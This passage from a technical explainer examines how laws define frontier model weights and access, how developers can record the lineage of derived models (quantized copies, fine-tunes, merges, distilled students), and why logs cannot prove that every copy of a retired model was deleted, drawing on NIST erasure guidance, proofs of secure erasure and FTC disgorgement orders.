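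K would probably fall outside both laws. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. If K's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

which is about a sixteenth of the limit. It is also below the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that a model belongs in its most advanced category.

The definitions cover more than the original files of a model above the limit. The operation count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model, so a developer's own fine-tune of a frontier model starts above the limit. Neither law mentions quantization, but a 4-bit copy is a version of a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so its parameters should count too.

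Under this definition, the master copy in the optimizer state would also count as model weights, because its parameters determine the model's outputs. The running averages of past updates don't determine the outputs, so they would not count on their own.

For a distilled student, a plain reading of the laws counts only the operations used to train it. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), New York's original act would also have covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. To meet the act's definition of distillation, a smaller model had to be trained using a larger model or its output and also have similar or equivalent capabilities.

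Even that version would not have covered many small student models. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 per hour, the training costs about $1 million, excluding the cost of generating the teacher's answers. The amended act repealed the original text, and its new definitions don't mention distillation.

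Neither state defines access. Both require large developers to publish a framework that includes their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". An employee who runs K on a company server without permission may not have modified or transferred its weights. A developer could set its own definition of access in the framework, including how it treats derived copies.

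The reporting rules also cover fewer events than an access log. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the contractor sold "summer-test" and nobody was hurt, that clause would not require a report, even for a model above the limit. The EU Code requires a report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach that includes the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was injured.

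SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined "covered model derivatives" to include unmodified copies of a covered model and some fine-tuned copies.

Federal export controls briefly addressed derived copies too. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models that put the weights of certain models in a new category, 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the category covered the parameters of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. "Parameters" meant any values learned in training.

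Under the rule, fine-tuning or quantizing a model trained abroad with American technology also did not change its status, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. This is close to basing control on descent, since a 4-bit copy or a fine-tune of a controlled model would have stayed controlled.

The rule had an exception for exports to companies based in certain countries, but the exporter had to tell the recipient that the weights were classified as 4E091. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists the rule as defunct.

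### Recording several grades of access

A developer that uses only one category of access will either miss important cases or fail to separate them from the rest. Suppose six people have downloaded a complete copy of K or its 4-bit version, 200 engineers have run K on company servers, and two million customers have chatted with it. A narrow rule might cover only some of the six. The capability rule would cover all 2,000,206 people without distinguishing the six who matter most.

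The developer could instead use several grades:

| Grade | What the person obtained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Outputs only | A customer chats with K |
| Fragment | Less than half of K's weights, or an adapter | An engineer loads one shard |
| Relative | A working model that descends from K but is outside the tolerance | A tester runs a heavily retrained fine-tune |
| Controlled access | At least half of K's weights, on company machines | An engineer evaluates K |
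| Possession | At least half of K's weights, on a machine the developer doesn't control | The contractor downloads the 4-bit copy |

The halfway limit is arbitrary, and a cautious developer could set it lower. It applies to the running total, so an engineer moves from "fragment" to "controlled access" after reading enough different shards. Users of the distilled student would not appear in this table unless the developer added a separate grade for them.

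The EU Code already makes some of these distinctions. It has separate measures for stored parameters, parameters in memory and access through interfaces, and it treats copying to an unmanaged device as a reason for an alert.

The main objection is that grades are harder to enforce than one clear rule. A storage system can block unauthorized users from opening a registered file, but it can't determine at the time of a request whether an unfamiliar 35 GB file is within 15% of K, or whether a merge is too distant to matter. Employees may also split up their reads to stay below a limit, and managers may argue for a lower grade to avoid an approval process.

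New York's law also gives large developers a legal reason to keep their published frameworks vague. If a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that promises to classify every read into five grades has more ways to break its promise than one that promises only to restrict access to its weights.

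These problems are less serious if the log records only what happened and auditors grade the access later. The log would show which parts of which files a person read and where the data went, so an auditor could recalculate the grades if the developer changed the tolerance or discovered that an unfamiliar file came from K. For permissions, the developer could still enforce a simple rule that nobody may move model weights off company machines without approval, and that a file of unknown origin counts as K until someone shows otherwise. That rule would have stopped the contractor's download, or at least required somebody to approve it, even though the name "summer-test" gave no hint of the file's contents.

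## Recording lineage when artifacts are made

A job that quantizes K has all the facts an auditor will later want, including which checkpoint it read, which settings it used and who started it. If nobody saves them, the auditor can't always recover them from the files. Weight comparisons don't show which of two related models came first, and the 8-billion-parameter student contains none of K's weights. A lineage record written during each job shows both the order of the models and the student's origin, and it takes up less than 100 KB, even with a digest for every tensor.

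Google argued for such records in a post on applying existing software-security tools to models. Inspecting a model isn't enough to show whether someone planted bad behaviour in it, so users need to know how its developer made it. Google treated training as a "build", the step that turns source code into a finished program, and the training data as an input to that build.

Someone can leave out or falsify a lineage record, so a developer has reason to use a fingerprint as well, which comes from the weights and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

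### Lineage as a graph

Lineage forms a directed graph in which each artifact is a node and each operation adds an edge from every input to the result. The table lists the edges in K's family.

| Artifact | Inputs, and what each supplied |
|---|---|
| Resharded copy | K (weights) |
| 4-bit copy | K (weights), calibration text (data) |
| Support | K (weights), customer-support chats (data) |
| Airline | Support (weights), one airline's chats (data) |
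| Code | K (weights), program code (data) |
| Merge | Support (weights), Code (weights) |
| K's answers | K (generator), prompts (data) |
| Student | Initial random checkpoint (weights), K's answers (data) |

The merge has two incoming weight arrows. The student also has two incoming arrows, but only one carries weights, and it doesn't come from K. A search from K along weight arrows therefore reaches the merge but misses the student. To find the student, the auditor also has to follow the arrows through K's answers.

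The graph can't contain a loop as long as every identifier refers to one fixed version, because a job can only read artifacts that already exist. If an engineer trained Support further and saved the result under the same identifier, Support would appear to be its own parent.

### A record for the 4-bit copy

Here is an invented record for "summer-test", the 4-bit copy that the contractor downloaded.

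| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | artifact-20388 |
| File hash | SHA-256: c71b…40de |
| Tensor-level hashes | One digest for each tensor of codes or scales, with the root 93fa…7c12 |
| Parents | K (weights), calibration set 12 (data) |
| Operation | Quantize with GPTQ |
| Settings | 4 bits, groups of 128, random seed 7 |
| Code version | Compression tool at commit 8d2e…f513, with a list of library versions |
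| Job | Job 77120, 09:10 to 11:40 UTC, 14 September 2026 |
| Operator | Employee 4417, through the account "eval-runner" |
| Storage location | /scratch/eval/summer-test |
| Signature | Made with the job system's key |

The identifier is separate from the file hash because an engineer may later reshard the 4-bit copy, which would change the file hash. The new files can have their own entry, with an arrow from the 4-bit copy's entry, and engineers can compare tensor-level hashes to confirm that the numbers are the same.

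The job system signs the record because if employee 4417 held the signing key, they could falsely list a public model as the parent. The signature should cover everything except the storage location, which changes whenever someone moves the file. The developer can log locations separately, and also needs them for the EU Code's registry of devices.

### Finding every access with one query

Suppose the developer keeps the arrows in one database table, the digests of each artifact's files in a second, and the access log in a third. The following query then returns every logged access to K or anything made from its weights:

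```
WITH RECURSIVE family(id) AS (
  SELECT 'K'
  UNION
  SELECT edges.child
  FROM edges JOIN family ON edges.parent = family.id
  WHERE edges.kind = 'weights'
)
SELECT log.person, log.time, log.action, files.artifact
FROM log JOIN files ON log.digest = files.digest
WHERE files.artifact IN (SELECT id FROM family);
```

The first half builds the list of relatives. It starts with K, then adds the resharded copy, the 4-bit copy, Support and Code. The next pass adds Airline and the merge. The search then stops because there is nothing new to add. The second half looks up the digests of all these artifacts in the access log.

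The auditor's earlier search for K's own digests missed the contractor's download. This query finds it because the digest in the log belongs to artifact-20388, which has a weight arrow from K. The query also shows which artifact each person read, so the auditor can grade the contractor differently from an engineer who opened Airline.

### Passing a sensitivity label along the arrows

The same arrows can carry a label that determines who may open a file. The simplest rule gives each new artifact the strictest label among its inputs:

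label(result) = max(label(input 1), label(input 2), …)

If K is at level 3, customer chats are at level 2 and public program code is at level 0, then Support and Code are both at level 3, and so is their merge.

A single number doesn't show why a file is sensitive, which matters when the reason no longer applies. Suppose K has the label "secret weights" and the support chats have the label "customer data". Support inherits both. If the developer later publishes K, it can remove "secret weights" from K and from its resharded and 4-bit copies. Support still needs "customer data", because models sometimes reproduce their training text. It also needs its own "secret weights" label, because publishing K doesn't publish the changes from fine-tuning.

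Labels have to stop being passed on at some point, or almost every file in the company ends up restricted. The "secret weights" label should not pass to K's replies to customers or to a table of its test scores, because these reveal very little about the weights. A label for a dangerous ability should pass through K's text to a student model trained on it, because the student may learn the ability from K's answers. The label can be dropped from the student if tests show that the student lacks the ability. Similar tests on a fine-tune of K are a weaker reason to drop the label, since whoever obtained the fine-tune might be able to train the ability back in.

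The developer should decide where to stop using a measured distance from K, such as the tolerance in its definition of access, rather than the number of steps. One long training run can change the weights much more than five light fine-tunes.

Whoever removes a label should add a signed entry with the reason and the evidence, and leave the arrow in place. Working out labels from the graph each time is also safer than copying them into every record. If a test later shows that K can help with cyberattacks, the developer can change K's entry once and every descendant inherits the new label.

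### What SLSA can express

Developers don't have to invent a format for these records. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for securing the steps between source code and finished software. The provenance format that SLSA recommends uses in-toto attestations, which pair the digests of some files with claims about them. Most of K's record fits into it:

| Part of K's record | Field |
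|---|---|
| File hash of the 4-bit copy | subject |
| Operation | buildType |
| Bits, group size and seed | externalParameters |
| K and the calibration text | resolvedDependencies |
| The system that ran the job | builder.id |
| Job number and times | invocationId, startedOn, finishedOn |

The operator and the tensor-level hashes need extension fields, which the format allows. Software must ignore any extension it doesn't recognise, so another company's tools might read the record but skip these fields.

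The list of inputs is the weak point for lineage. It is unordered and has no standard field to show whether an input supplied weights or text. The developer can annotate each input, but other developers' tools may not be able to interpret the annotations. The list may also be incomplete, because even at Build Level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to include every input. It does require user-set parameters to be complete at that level.

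Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, released in November 2025, added requirements for managing source code (SLSA, 2025). The specification now has tracks for source code and builds, but none for models. Google argued that models need no special extension, but acknowledged that the format needed more work to describe datasets and pretrained models as inputs.

### Formats for media and software inventories

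The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed its format mainly to record how people make and edit images and video. A signed manifest lists a file's "ingredients", and C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies this to models. Fine-tunes and adapters each have two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, so adapters belong in K's graph too. During training, each checkpoint should list the previous checkpoint and the training data, so that later releases lead back to a shared ancestor.

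The guidance doesn't discuss quantization, merging or distillation, and it leaves combinations of several models for the future. It lets developers state in a model's manifest whether others may train on the model or its outputs. K's developer could use this to forbid distillation, but the statement wouldn't prevent distillation or record that it had happened. C2PA has since updated the core specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), to version 2.3, dated 5 January.

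CycloneDX is a format for bills of materials, which list the parts of a product. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7, which covers machine-learning models as well as software and hardware. According to CycloneDX's *Pedigree*, a component's pedigree can list its ancestors, its descendants and alternative versions called variants. A pedigree can include several ancestors, so the format can represent a model merged from others.

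OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) says developers should use these fields for fine-tunes, quantized copies, format conversions, pruned models and adapters. It also shows how to identify one quantized file in a repository that holds several, by repository name, exact commit and file name. But its fine-tune example identifies the parent, a Llama model from Meta, by repository name alone, with no commit or digest, and mentions the operation only in a line of free text. If Meta changed the files in that repository, the record wouldn't show which version the fine-tune came from.

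Variants can be used to record fingerprint results. According to *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's documentation for a CycloneDX library, they can record relatives whose exact relation is unknown. An independence test that matches K to an unfamiliar model indicates that the two are related, but not how.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for software inventories, links items with named relationships. SPDX's *RelationshipType* has no relationship specific to quantizing, merging or distilling, but a developer can combine the general ones:

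- for the 4-bit copy, a build "hasInput" K and "hasOutput" the copy;
- for the merge, one build "hasInput" both Support and Code;
- for the student, K "generates" the answers, and the student is "trainedOn" them.

SPDX shows distillation more clearly than a plain list of ancestors does, because it records the teacher's answers as a step between teacher and student. But a record can omit all of this and still meet the rules of the AI profile, the part of SPDX for AI systems. SPDX's *AI* page requires two licence relationships for each AI package but does not require a link to a parent model.

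The upcoming SPDX 3.1 has 76 relationship types instead of 59 and an updated AI profile, according to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026). SPDX (2026) released the first candidate for review in January and warns that some features may change before the final release.

### Hugging Face's base-model field

The lineage record most people encounter is a line of metadata on a Hugging Face model page. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the uploader names one base model, or several for a merge. The site then infers whether the new model is an adapter, a merge, a quantized copy or a fine-tune, unless the uploader specifies this directly.

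Hugging Face used a single field, "base_model", for every kind of derived model partly for convenience. In *Add base_model*, Hugging Face employee julien-c added the missing field to a quantized copy. The copy's owner objected that the name was confusing because merges already used it. julien-c replied that the company had considered finer categories but that "i was lazy to do it at the time".

The field gives less information than K's record does. It identifies a repository but not a fixed version, and it lists a merge's parents without their proportions. The four relations also don't include distillation. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the natural entry is the Qwen model that supplied the weights, which leaves no obvious place for the teacher, R1.

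### How complete the public records are

Parent fields on Hugging Face are voluntary. According to its *LLM Course documentation*, users can publish a model without a model card, the page that holds this metadata.

Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned models, a figure they called conservative because some fine-tunes lack proper metadata and the site's interface can't reliably identify them. Their percentages imply only about 1,600 base models, so if they counted the unidentified fine-tunes as base models, they missed at most about 1,600. If they instead excluded those fine-tunes, the survey gives no upper limit on how many they missed.

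Even fields that uploaders fill in can be inconsistent. The dataset behind *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), which runs to March 2025, contains 11 values for a model's relation to its base model, although the documentation lists four. Neither this number nor the count of fine-tunes gives an error rate.

A researcher could estimate the error rate in declared parents by randomly sampling, say, 400 models whose declared parent has the same architecture and running Zhu and colleagues' exact test on each pair. If 20 pairs fail to match, about 5% of such records probably name a parent from the wrong family, give or take two percentage points. Some failures might come from reordered units, so the researcher should retest those pairs with the robust test. The true error rate would be higher, because a model that names its grandparent as its parent would pass.

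At NVIDIA, signatures have spread faster than lineage records. The company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, just before publication, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its tutorial shows how to verify a model called "dashcamnet:pruned_onnx_v1.0.5", whose name suggests that it is a pruned model converted to the ONNX format. A successful check confirms that NVIDIA published these files, but the file hashes don't identify the unpruned model.

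The signing format allows optional metadata, so a publisher could record the parent checkpoint there. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025), Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues describe model signatures as a first step, with signatures for datasets and other metadata to follow.

### How records fail

A developer can make its internal job system write a record every time it produces an artifact. Employee 4417 can still avoid creating a record by running a private script on a machine outside that system. The 4-bit copy then has no record, so the query for K's family again fails to return the contractor.

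A record can also name a false parent, because someone chose the wrong name from a menu or wanted to hide the real one. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a handbook chapter on ordinary software, treats every field as a claim until evidence justifies it. A signature shows who made the claim, but if the job system copies the parent's name from a form that an employee filled in, its signature doesn't make the name more reliable. The system should instead record the digests of the files that the job opened.

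Many such errors come to light if the developer checks new files against the weights it already has:

1. Scan company storage for new files above a certain size, such as 1 GB, and look for a record of each one.
2. Compare the file and tensor digests with those in the registry.
3. If they don't match, decode the file if necessary and run the exact independence test against every base model of the same architecture.
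4. Compare the result with the declared parents, and hold the file for review if they disagree.
5. If the family is right, measure the file's distance from the declared parent and from that parent's close relatives.

False matches should be rare. With 5,000 new files a month, 40 base models and a p-value threshold of 10⁻⁸, the expected number is at most 0.002 a month.

| Failure | What the check would find | What it could miss |
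|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy from an untracked job | A file without a record that matches K | The person who made it and the settings |
| Fine-tune of K recorded as a Qwen model | A match with K and none with Qwen | A model whose maker disguised the weights |
| Fine-tune of Support recorded as a fine-tune of K | A shorter distance to Support than to K | Cases where training moved the weights too little or too much |
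| Merge recorded as a fine-tune of Support | Weights that lie between Support and Code | A second parent that isn't in the registry |
| Student recorded without its teacher | Nothing | The connection to K |
| Exact manual copy on company storage | A known digest in a new location | Copies on machines that the scan doesn't reach |

For quantization, the developer can also rerun some of the recorded jobs and compare the outputs. If it reruns a random 5% of jobs and 20 records are false in a way that changes the output, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 60 false records, the chance is about 95%. This check is therefore better at detecting repeated carelessness than a single deliberately false record.

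### Proving that an operation took place

Repeating a job requires access to K, but an outsider, such as a regulator or a customer, may need to know that a 4-bit model came from K without seeing either set of weights. A zero-knowledge proof could show this, because it lets one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

The developer would first publish a commitment to each model, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For plain rounding, it would then prove that every code is the nearest integer. If w is an original weight, s the group's scale and q the code, this means

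|w − sq| ≤ s/2

The proof would cover 70 billion such inequalities, and the outsider would check it without learning any of the weights.

The proof would also have to show that these weights match K's commitment. If the commitment is based on SHA-256, which processes data in 64-byte blocks, the proof has to cover hashing about 2.2 billion blocks. This takes more work than proving the rounding, so a commitment designed for such proofs would be better.

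Training is much harder to prove because it involves far more arithmetic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the job itself. At the GPU speed and price used in the earlier estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model, the costs would be:

| Job | Operations | Cost of the job | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning K on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | $58 | $58,000 |
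| Training K on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $8.8 million | $8.8 billion |

Plain rounding needs only a few operations per weight, less than a hundred-millionth of the work in this small fine-tune. If real proofs have anything like this overhead, a company might be able to prove how it compressed K, or perhaps how it fine-tuned K, but not how it trained K from scratch.

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, review proofs for separate stages such as training, evaluation and use. They knew of no system that connected all the stages, so that the output of one proven step became the input of the next. Tracing Airline to K would require such a connection, because the proof that Airline came from Support and the proof that Support came from K must use the same commitment to Support's weights. They also found no general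 standard for distributing these proofs, only standards within particular systems such as certain blockchains.

A proof covers only the operation that someone chose to prove. If an employee makes a second 4-bit copy with a private script, the proof for the first copy remains valid but does not show that the second exists.

Signed records are far easier to produce, but they require trust in the software that signs them. Balan and colleagues point out this weakness in C2PA's system for photographs. Editing software can sign an image again after a change, so anyone who compromises the software can sign a forgery. Someone who compromised K's job system could likewise sign a false record. C2PA's guidance offers a partial remedy, which is to include an attestation of the software and hardware that produced a model. An auditor could then check that the approved quantization program ran on an approved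 machine, but would still have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

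## Why a log cannot show that every copy was deleted

Suppose K's developer retires K. The EU Code lets the developer stop protecting K's parameters once it has securely deleted them, so it deletes K and every copy listed in the lineage graph, then gives the auditor a log with a deletion entry for each file. The log is good evidence that the developer deleted those files, but much weaker evidence that no copy of K remains.

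### Two worlds with the same log

The argument has four steps:

1. A log records events on the systems that report to it.
2. "No copy of K remains" is a claim about every storage device in the world, including devices that report to no log.
3. Someone can therefore keep a copy without adding, removing or changing a log entry.
4. The same log can exist whether or not a copy remains, so reading it can't settle the question.

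In a hypothetical case, a technician replaces a failing drive on 20 September. The drive holds the 4-bit copy, and the log records the replacement. On 1 October the developer deletes all the files it knows about. The technician may have shredded the old drive, or he may have taken it home, still working well enough to read. The log is byte-for-byte identical either way, so any method that uses only the log must give the same answer. If that answer is "no copy remains", it is wrong if he kept the drive.

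A log with no sign of copying is still evidence that no copy remains. Suppose that before reading the log, the auditor thinks there is a 90% chance that no copy remains, a 6% chance that someone copied K over a monitored route, and a 4% chance that someone used an unmonitored one. If the monitoring is perfect, a clean log rules out copying over a monitored route, and the chance that no copy remains rises to 90/94, or about 96%. Studying the log for longer can't raise that chance, because the log would look the same in both of the remaining cases.

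### Tamper-evident logs

The developer may reply that nobody could have altered its log. In a common design, each entry's digest also covers the digest before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes or removes entry 500 out of 10,000, every digest from that entry on changes, and an auditor who kept the last digest will notice.

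This protects the entries that the system made. When the technician takes the drive home, no system makes an entry, so he has nothing to remove. All 10,000 digests are valid whether or not he took the drive. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an event that was never logged leaves no gap in the numbers. If a program writes an entry every minute, switching logging off would leave a visible gap, but only on a machine that was already logging.

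### The missing premise

The auditor could validly conclude that no copy remains by adding the premise that the developer monitored every path by which K's data could leave, from the moment the weights existed, and recognized the data whenever it moved. The log can't establish this premise because it has no entries from unmonitored paths. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as network plans, hardware inventories and building inspections.

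For K, the premise runs into several problems:

- **Timing.** A checkpoint from the day before training ended is almost the same model as K. Monitoring must therefore have covered the training machines before K was finished.
- **Hardware.** The 4-bit copy fits on a 64 GB memory card.
- **Recognition.** The contractor downloaded "summer-test" over a monitored path, but the auditor's search didn't recognize the file. If someone had encrypted it first, a weight fingerprint would have missed it too.
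- **Other companies.** A cloud provider's staff can reach machines whose logs the developer never sees.

Small doubts about each path add up. If K's data could leave by 20 paths, and the developer is 99% sure that it monitored each one completely, the chance that it monitored all 20 completely is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, assuming monitoring failures are independent. To be 99% sure of all 20, it would need to be about 99.95% sure of each.

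The premise is easier to defend for an isolated system. If the developer had trained and run K in one building with no outside network connection, and guards had searched everyone who left, there would be fewer paths to check. Few commercial models could operate this way, because customers need to reach them.

### Where copies survive an honest deletion

Copies can also survive when everybody follows instructions.

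| Place | Why K might still be there |
|---|---|
| Backups | A backup service copied K's files every night and keeps them for a year |
| Snapshots | A snapshot preserves a disk as it was at one moment, so it keeps files that someone later deletes |
| Server caches | Servers that run K keep it on local drives so they can restart quickly |
| Crash dumps | When a program fails, the machine may write its memory, including K's weights, to a file |
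| Cloud provider | The provider keeps several copies of each file and clears them on its own schedule |
| Outside evaluators | A testing company received K and has backups of its own |
| Deduplicated storage | The system keeps a stored chunk for as long as any file uses it |

Deduplicated storage can preserve most of K after it is deleted. Suppose a fine-tune changed only ten of K's 700 tensors. When the developer deletes K, the system can free the chunks storing K's versions of those ten. It has to keep the other 690 tensors because the fine-tune still uses them.

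BitX compression can preserve all of K. The developer must rebuild Support as a complete file before deleting K, and if the old XOR delta stays behind, anyone with both files can recover K. Here is one weight:

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0 | 01111110 | 0000001 | 0.50390625 |
| Stored delta | 0 | 00000000 | 0000001 | |
| Support XOR delta | 0 | 01111110 | 0000000 | 0.5, as in K |

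The same operation on the other weights restores K exactly, although the developer deleted every file that the registry lists as K.

A deletion order should therefore cover every set of files from which someone could rebuild K, even if no single file in the set would be enough. It should also cover the optimizer state and the 4-bit copy.

How much further the order should go depends on its purpose. If K is dangerous because it can help with cyberattacks, then Support, the merge and the distilled student may be dangerous too, and the developer should delete or test each one. If the developer had no right to use some of K's training data, the order should cover every model that the lineage graph traces to that data. The student is a hard case here because it learned from K's answers, not from the data. If K is merely out of date, there is no reason to delete Support.

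### Wiping storage devices

Once the developer has found a copy, it can do a good deal to show that it erased that copy. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* is the United States government's main guidance on erasure. The current version, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced a 2014 edition in September 2025. It concentrates on how an organization should run an erasure program and refers readers to other standards for most technical details.

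The July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort" and describes three methods. *Clear* replaces the data in every location a user can address, which defeats simple recovery tools. *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory but may leave the device usable. *Destroy* also makes the device unusable, for example by melting it.

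All three go further than an ordinary delete command, which usually removes a file's entry from the directory and leaves its bytes in place until something overwrites them. Even overwriting can miss data. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical capacity but lets users address only 900 GB, and it may put their data anywhere in the full 1,024 GB. Someone who overwrites all 900 GB could leave 124 GB of old data, more than three times the size of K's 4-bit copy. Many drives have a built-in purge command that also reaches the space users can't address, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly.

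The draft includes a sample certificate for recording each erasure. A developer with careful records could make a convincing case that it wiped a particular drive. But the draft assumes the organization already knows where its information is, and warns that an organization that doesn't "will likely lose control of some media containing sensitive data." The drive at the technician's home would have no certificate, and nobody would know that one was missing.

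### Destroying the key

If the developer encrypted K before storing it anywhere, it can destroy the key instead of the files, a method called cryptographic erasure. A typical key is 32 bytes, about a four-billionth of K's size. Erasing it takes a fraction of a second and makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including backups the developer has forgotten. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that this may be the only workable method for cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical drives.

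The auditor then has two new questions to answer. The first is whether anyone copied the key. It can be written as just 64 hexadecimal digits, so an employee could photograph it. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft advises using the method only when the organization can sanitize all copies of the key. It also warns against relying on the method after the key has been backed up, unless the organization knows how and where the backup system stored the copies. NIST notes that the final version adds guidance on when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. The problem is smaller if a tamper-resistant chip creates the key and never releases it.

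Someone may also have kept decrypted weights, since every server that ran K had them in memory. If employee 4417 made "summer-test" from those weights and saved it without encryption, destroying K's key has no effect on it. The draft likewise rules out this method for a device that held sensitive data before encryption was turned on.

A developer can prepare for this by giving each model in K's family its own key and encrypting all those keys with a single family key. Destroying the family key would make every file in the family unreadable. To keep Support, the developer would encrypt Support's key separately before destroying the family key.

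When the developer destroys the key, the log contains the same entry whether or not somebody photographed the key beforehand, so the log cannot show whether a copy of the key survives.

### Filling a device's memory

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to prove that a small device, such as a wireless sensor, has erased its memory, without trusting the device's software. A verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's entire writable memory, and the device has to send it all back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns everything had no room for anything else.

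Suppose a machine has exactly 100 GB of writable memory and is secretly keeping K's 4-bit copy, which takes up 35 GB. The verifier sends 100 GB of random data. The machine can store only 65 GB of it and must guess the other 35 GB, or 280 billion bits. Its chance of guessing every bit correctly is 1 in 2²⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The machine can send a much shorter reply by returning a keyed checksum of the data instead of the data itself. The key is the last 128 or more bits it receives. The machine can't begin the calculation before the key arrives, so it has to store everything else first. An ordinary hash wouldn't work, because the machine could compute it as the data came in and throw the data away.

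To save computing time, the verifier can ask for a checksum of only some randomly chosen blocks. If the machine failed to store a fraction f of the blocks and the verifier checks t of them, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − f)ᵗ

In Perito and Tsudik's example, malicious code occupies 1% of the blocks and the verifier checks 512 blocks. They give the chance of detection as 99.94%, but their formula gives about 99.4%, so the chance of missing the code is about ten times what their figure implies.

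The method is harder to use on a large server. If the server has 10 TB of storage, the 4-bit copy takes up 0.35% of it, so checking 512 blocks would catch the copy about 83% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in a million would require checking about 3,900 blocks. Filling the server with random data would take a little over two hours at 10 gigabits per second, whereas Perito and Tsudik needed about a minute to fill a sensor with 644 KB of memory.

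The time is less of a problem than the assumptions:

- The verifier must know exactly how much memory the device has. A hidden memory card would be enough to hold the 4-bit copy.
- Nobody has modified the hardware, and a small program in read-only memory carries out the test.
- The device can't get help from another machine, which could store the random data for it. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming a sensor's radio. For a server, the verifier would have to disconnect every other cable.

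Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) considers an attacker on the connection between the verifier and the device. But even a perfect test covers only one machine at one time, and that machine could have sent K elsewhere before the test.

### Hardware that reports on itself

An alternative is remote attestation, in which a protected component inside the machine measures the software or memory and signs the result with a key that the rest of the machine can't read. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) uses it to prove that simple embedded devices have updated their software, been reset, or erased their memory.

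For K, the developer could use servers that decrypt the weights only inside protected memory. The program handling the weights would have no export function and would erase them on command. Each server would sign a statement that it was running this program and had erased the weights. The auditor would have to trust the manufacturer and the program, and assume that nobody had found a way to extract data from the protected memory.

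K must also have been inside such hardware from the start of training. If an ordinary machine ever held the weights, the signed statements can't rule out a copy made there.

### Why ordinary data allows no deletion certificate

Quantum physics makes a real deletion certificate possible. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described one in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020). A sender encodes each random bit in a quantum particle in one of two ways and keeps the choice secret. Measuring the particle in the matching way reveals the bit, while measuring it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit.

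The sender uses the bits encoded in the first way to encrypt a message, and those encoded in the second way as checks. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the second way and reports the results. The check bits match what the sender encoded, and the measurement destroys the bits needed to read the message. Even someone who later learns the sender's secret key can't recover the message.

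A recipient who instead measured the particles in the first way, to save the message, would get each check bit right only half the time. With 100 check bits, the chance of passing would be about 1 in 10³⁰.

The scheme relies on nobody being able to perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, which isn't true of ordinary bits. Suppose a company computes a certificate from K's files and offers it as proof that it deleted them. It could have copied the files first, run the same computation on the originals, and deleted only those. The certificate would be identical whether or not the company kept a copy, so it can't prove deletion.

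Methods such as memory filling get around this only by adding assumptions about the machine. Quantum encryption wouldn't solve the developer's problem either, because somebody has to decrypt K to run it on ordinary computers, and the decrypted weights can then be copied like any other data.

### What regulators accept

In practice, regulators accept a company's sworn statement that it has deleted a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy models they built from improperly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected data from Facebook users. Digiday quotes the order as covering "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data.

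In January 2021 the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to destroy photos and videos from users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to destroy any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric information it had collected from Ever users.

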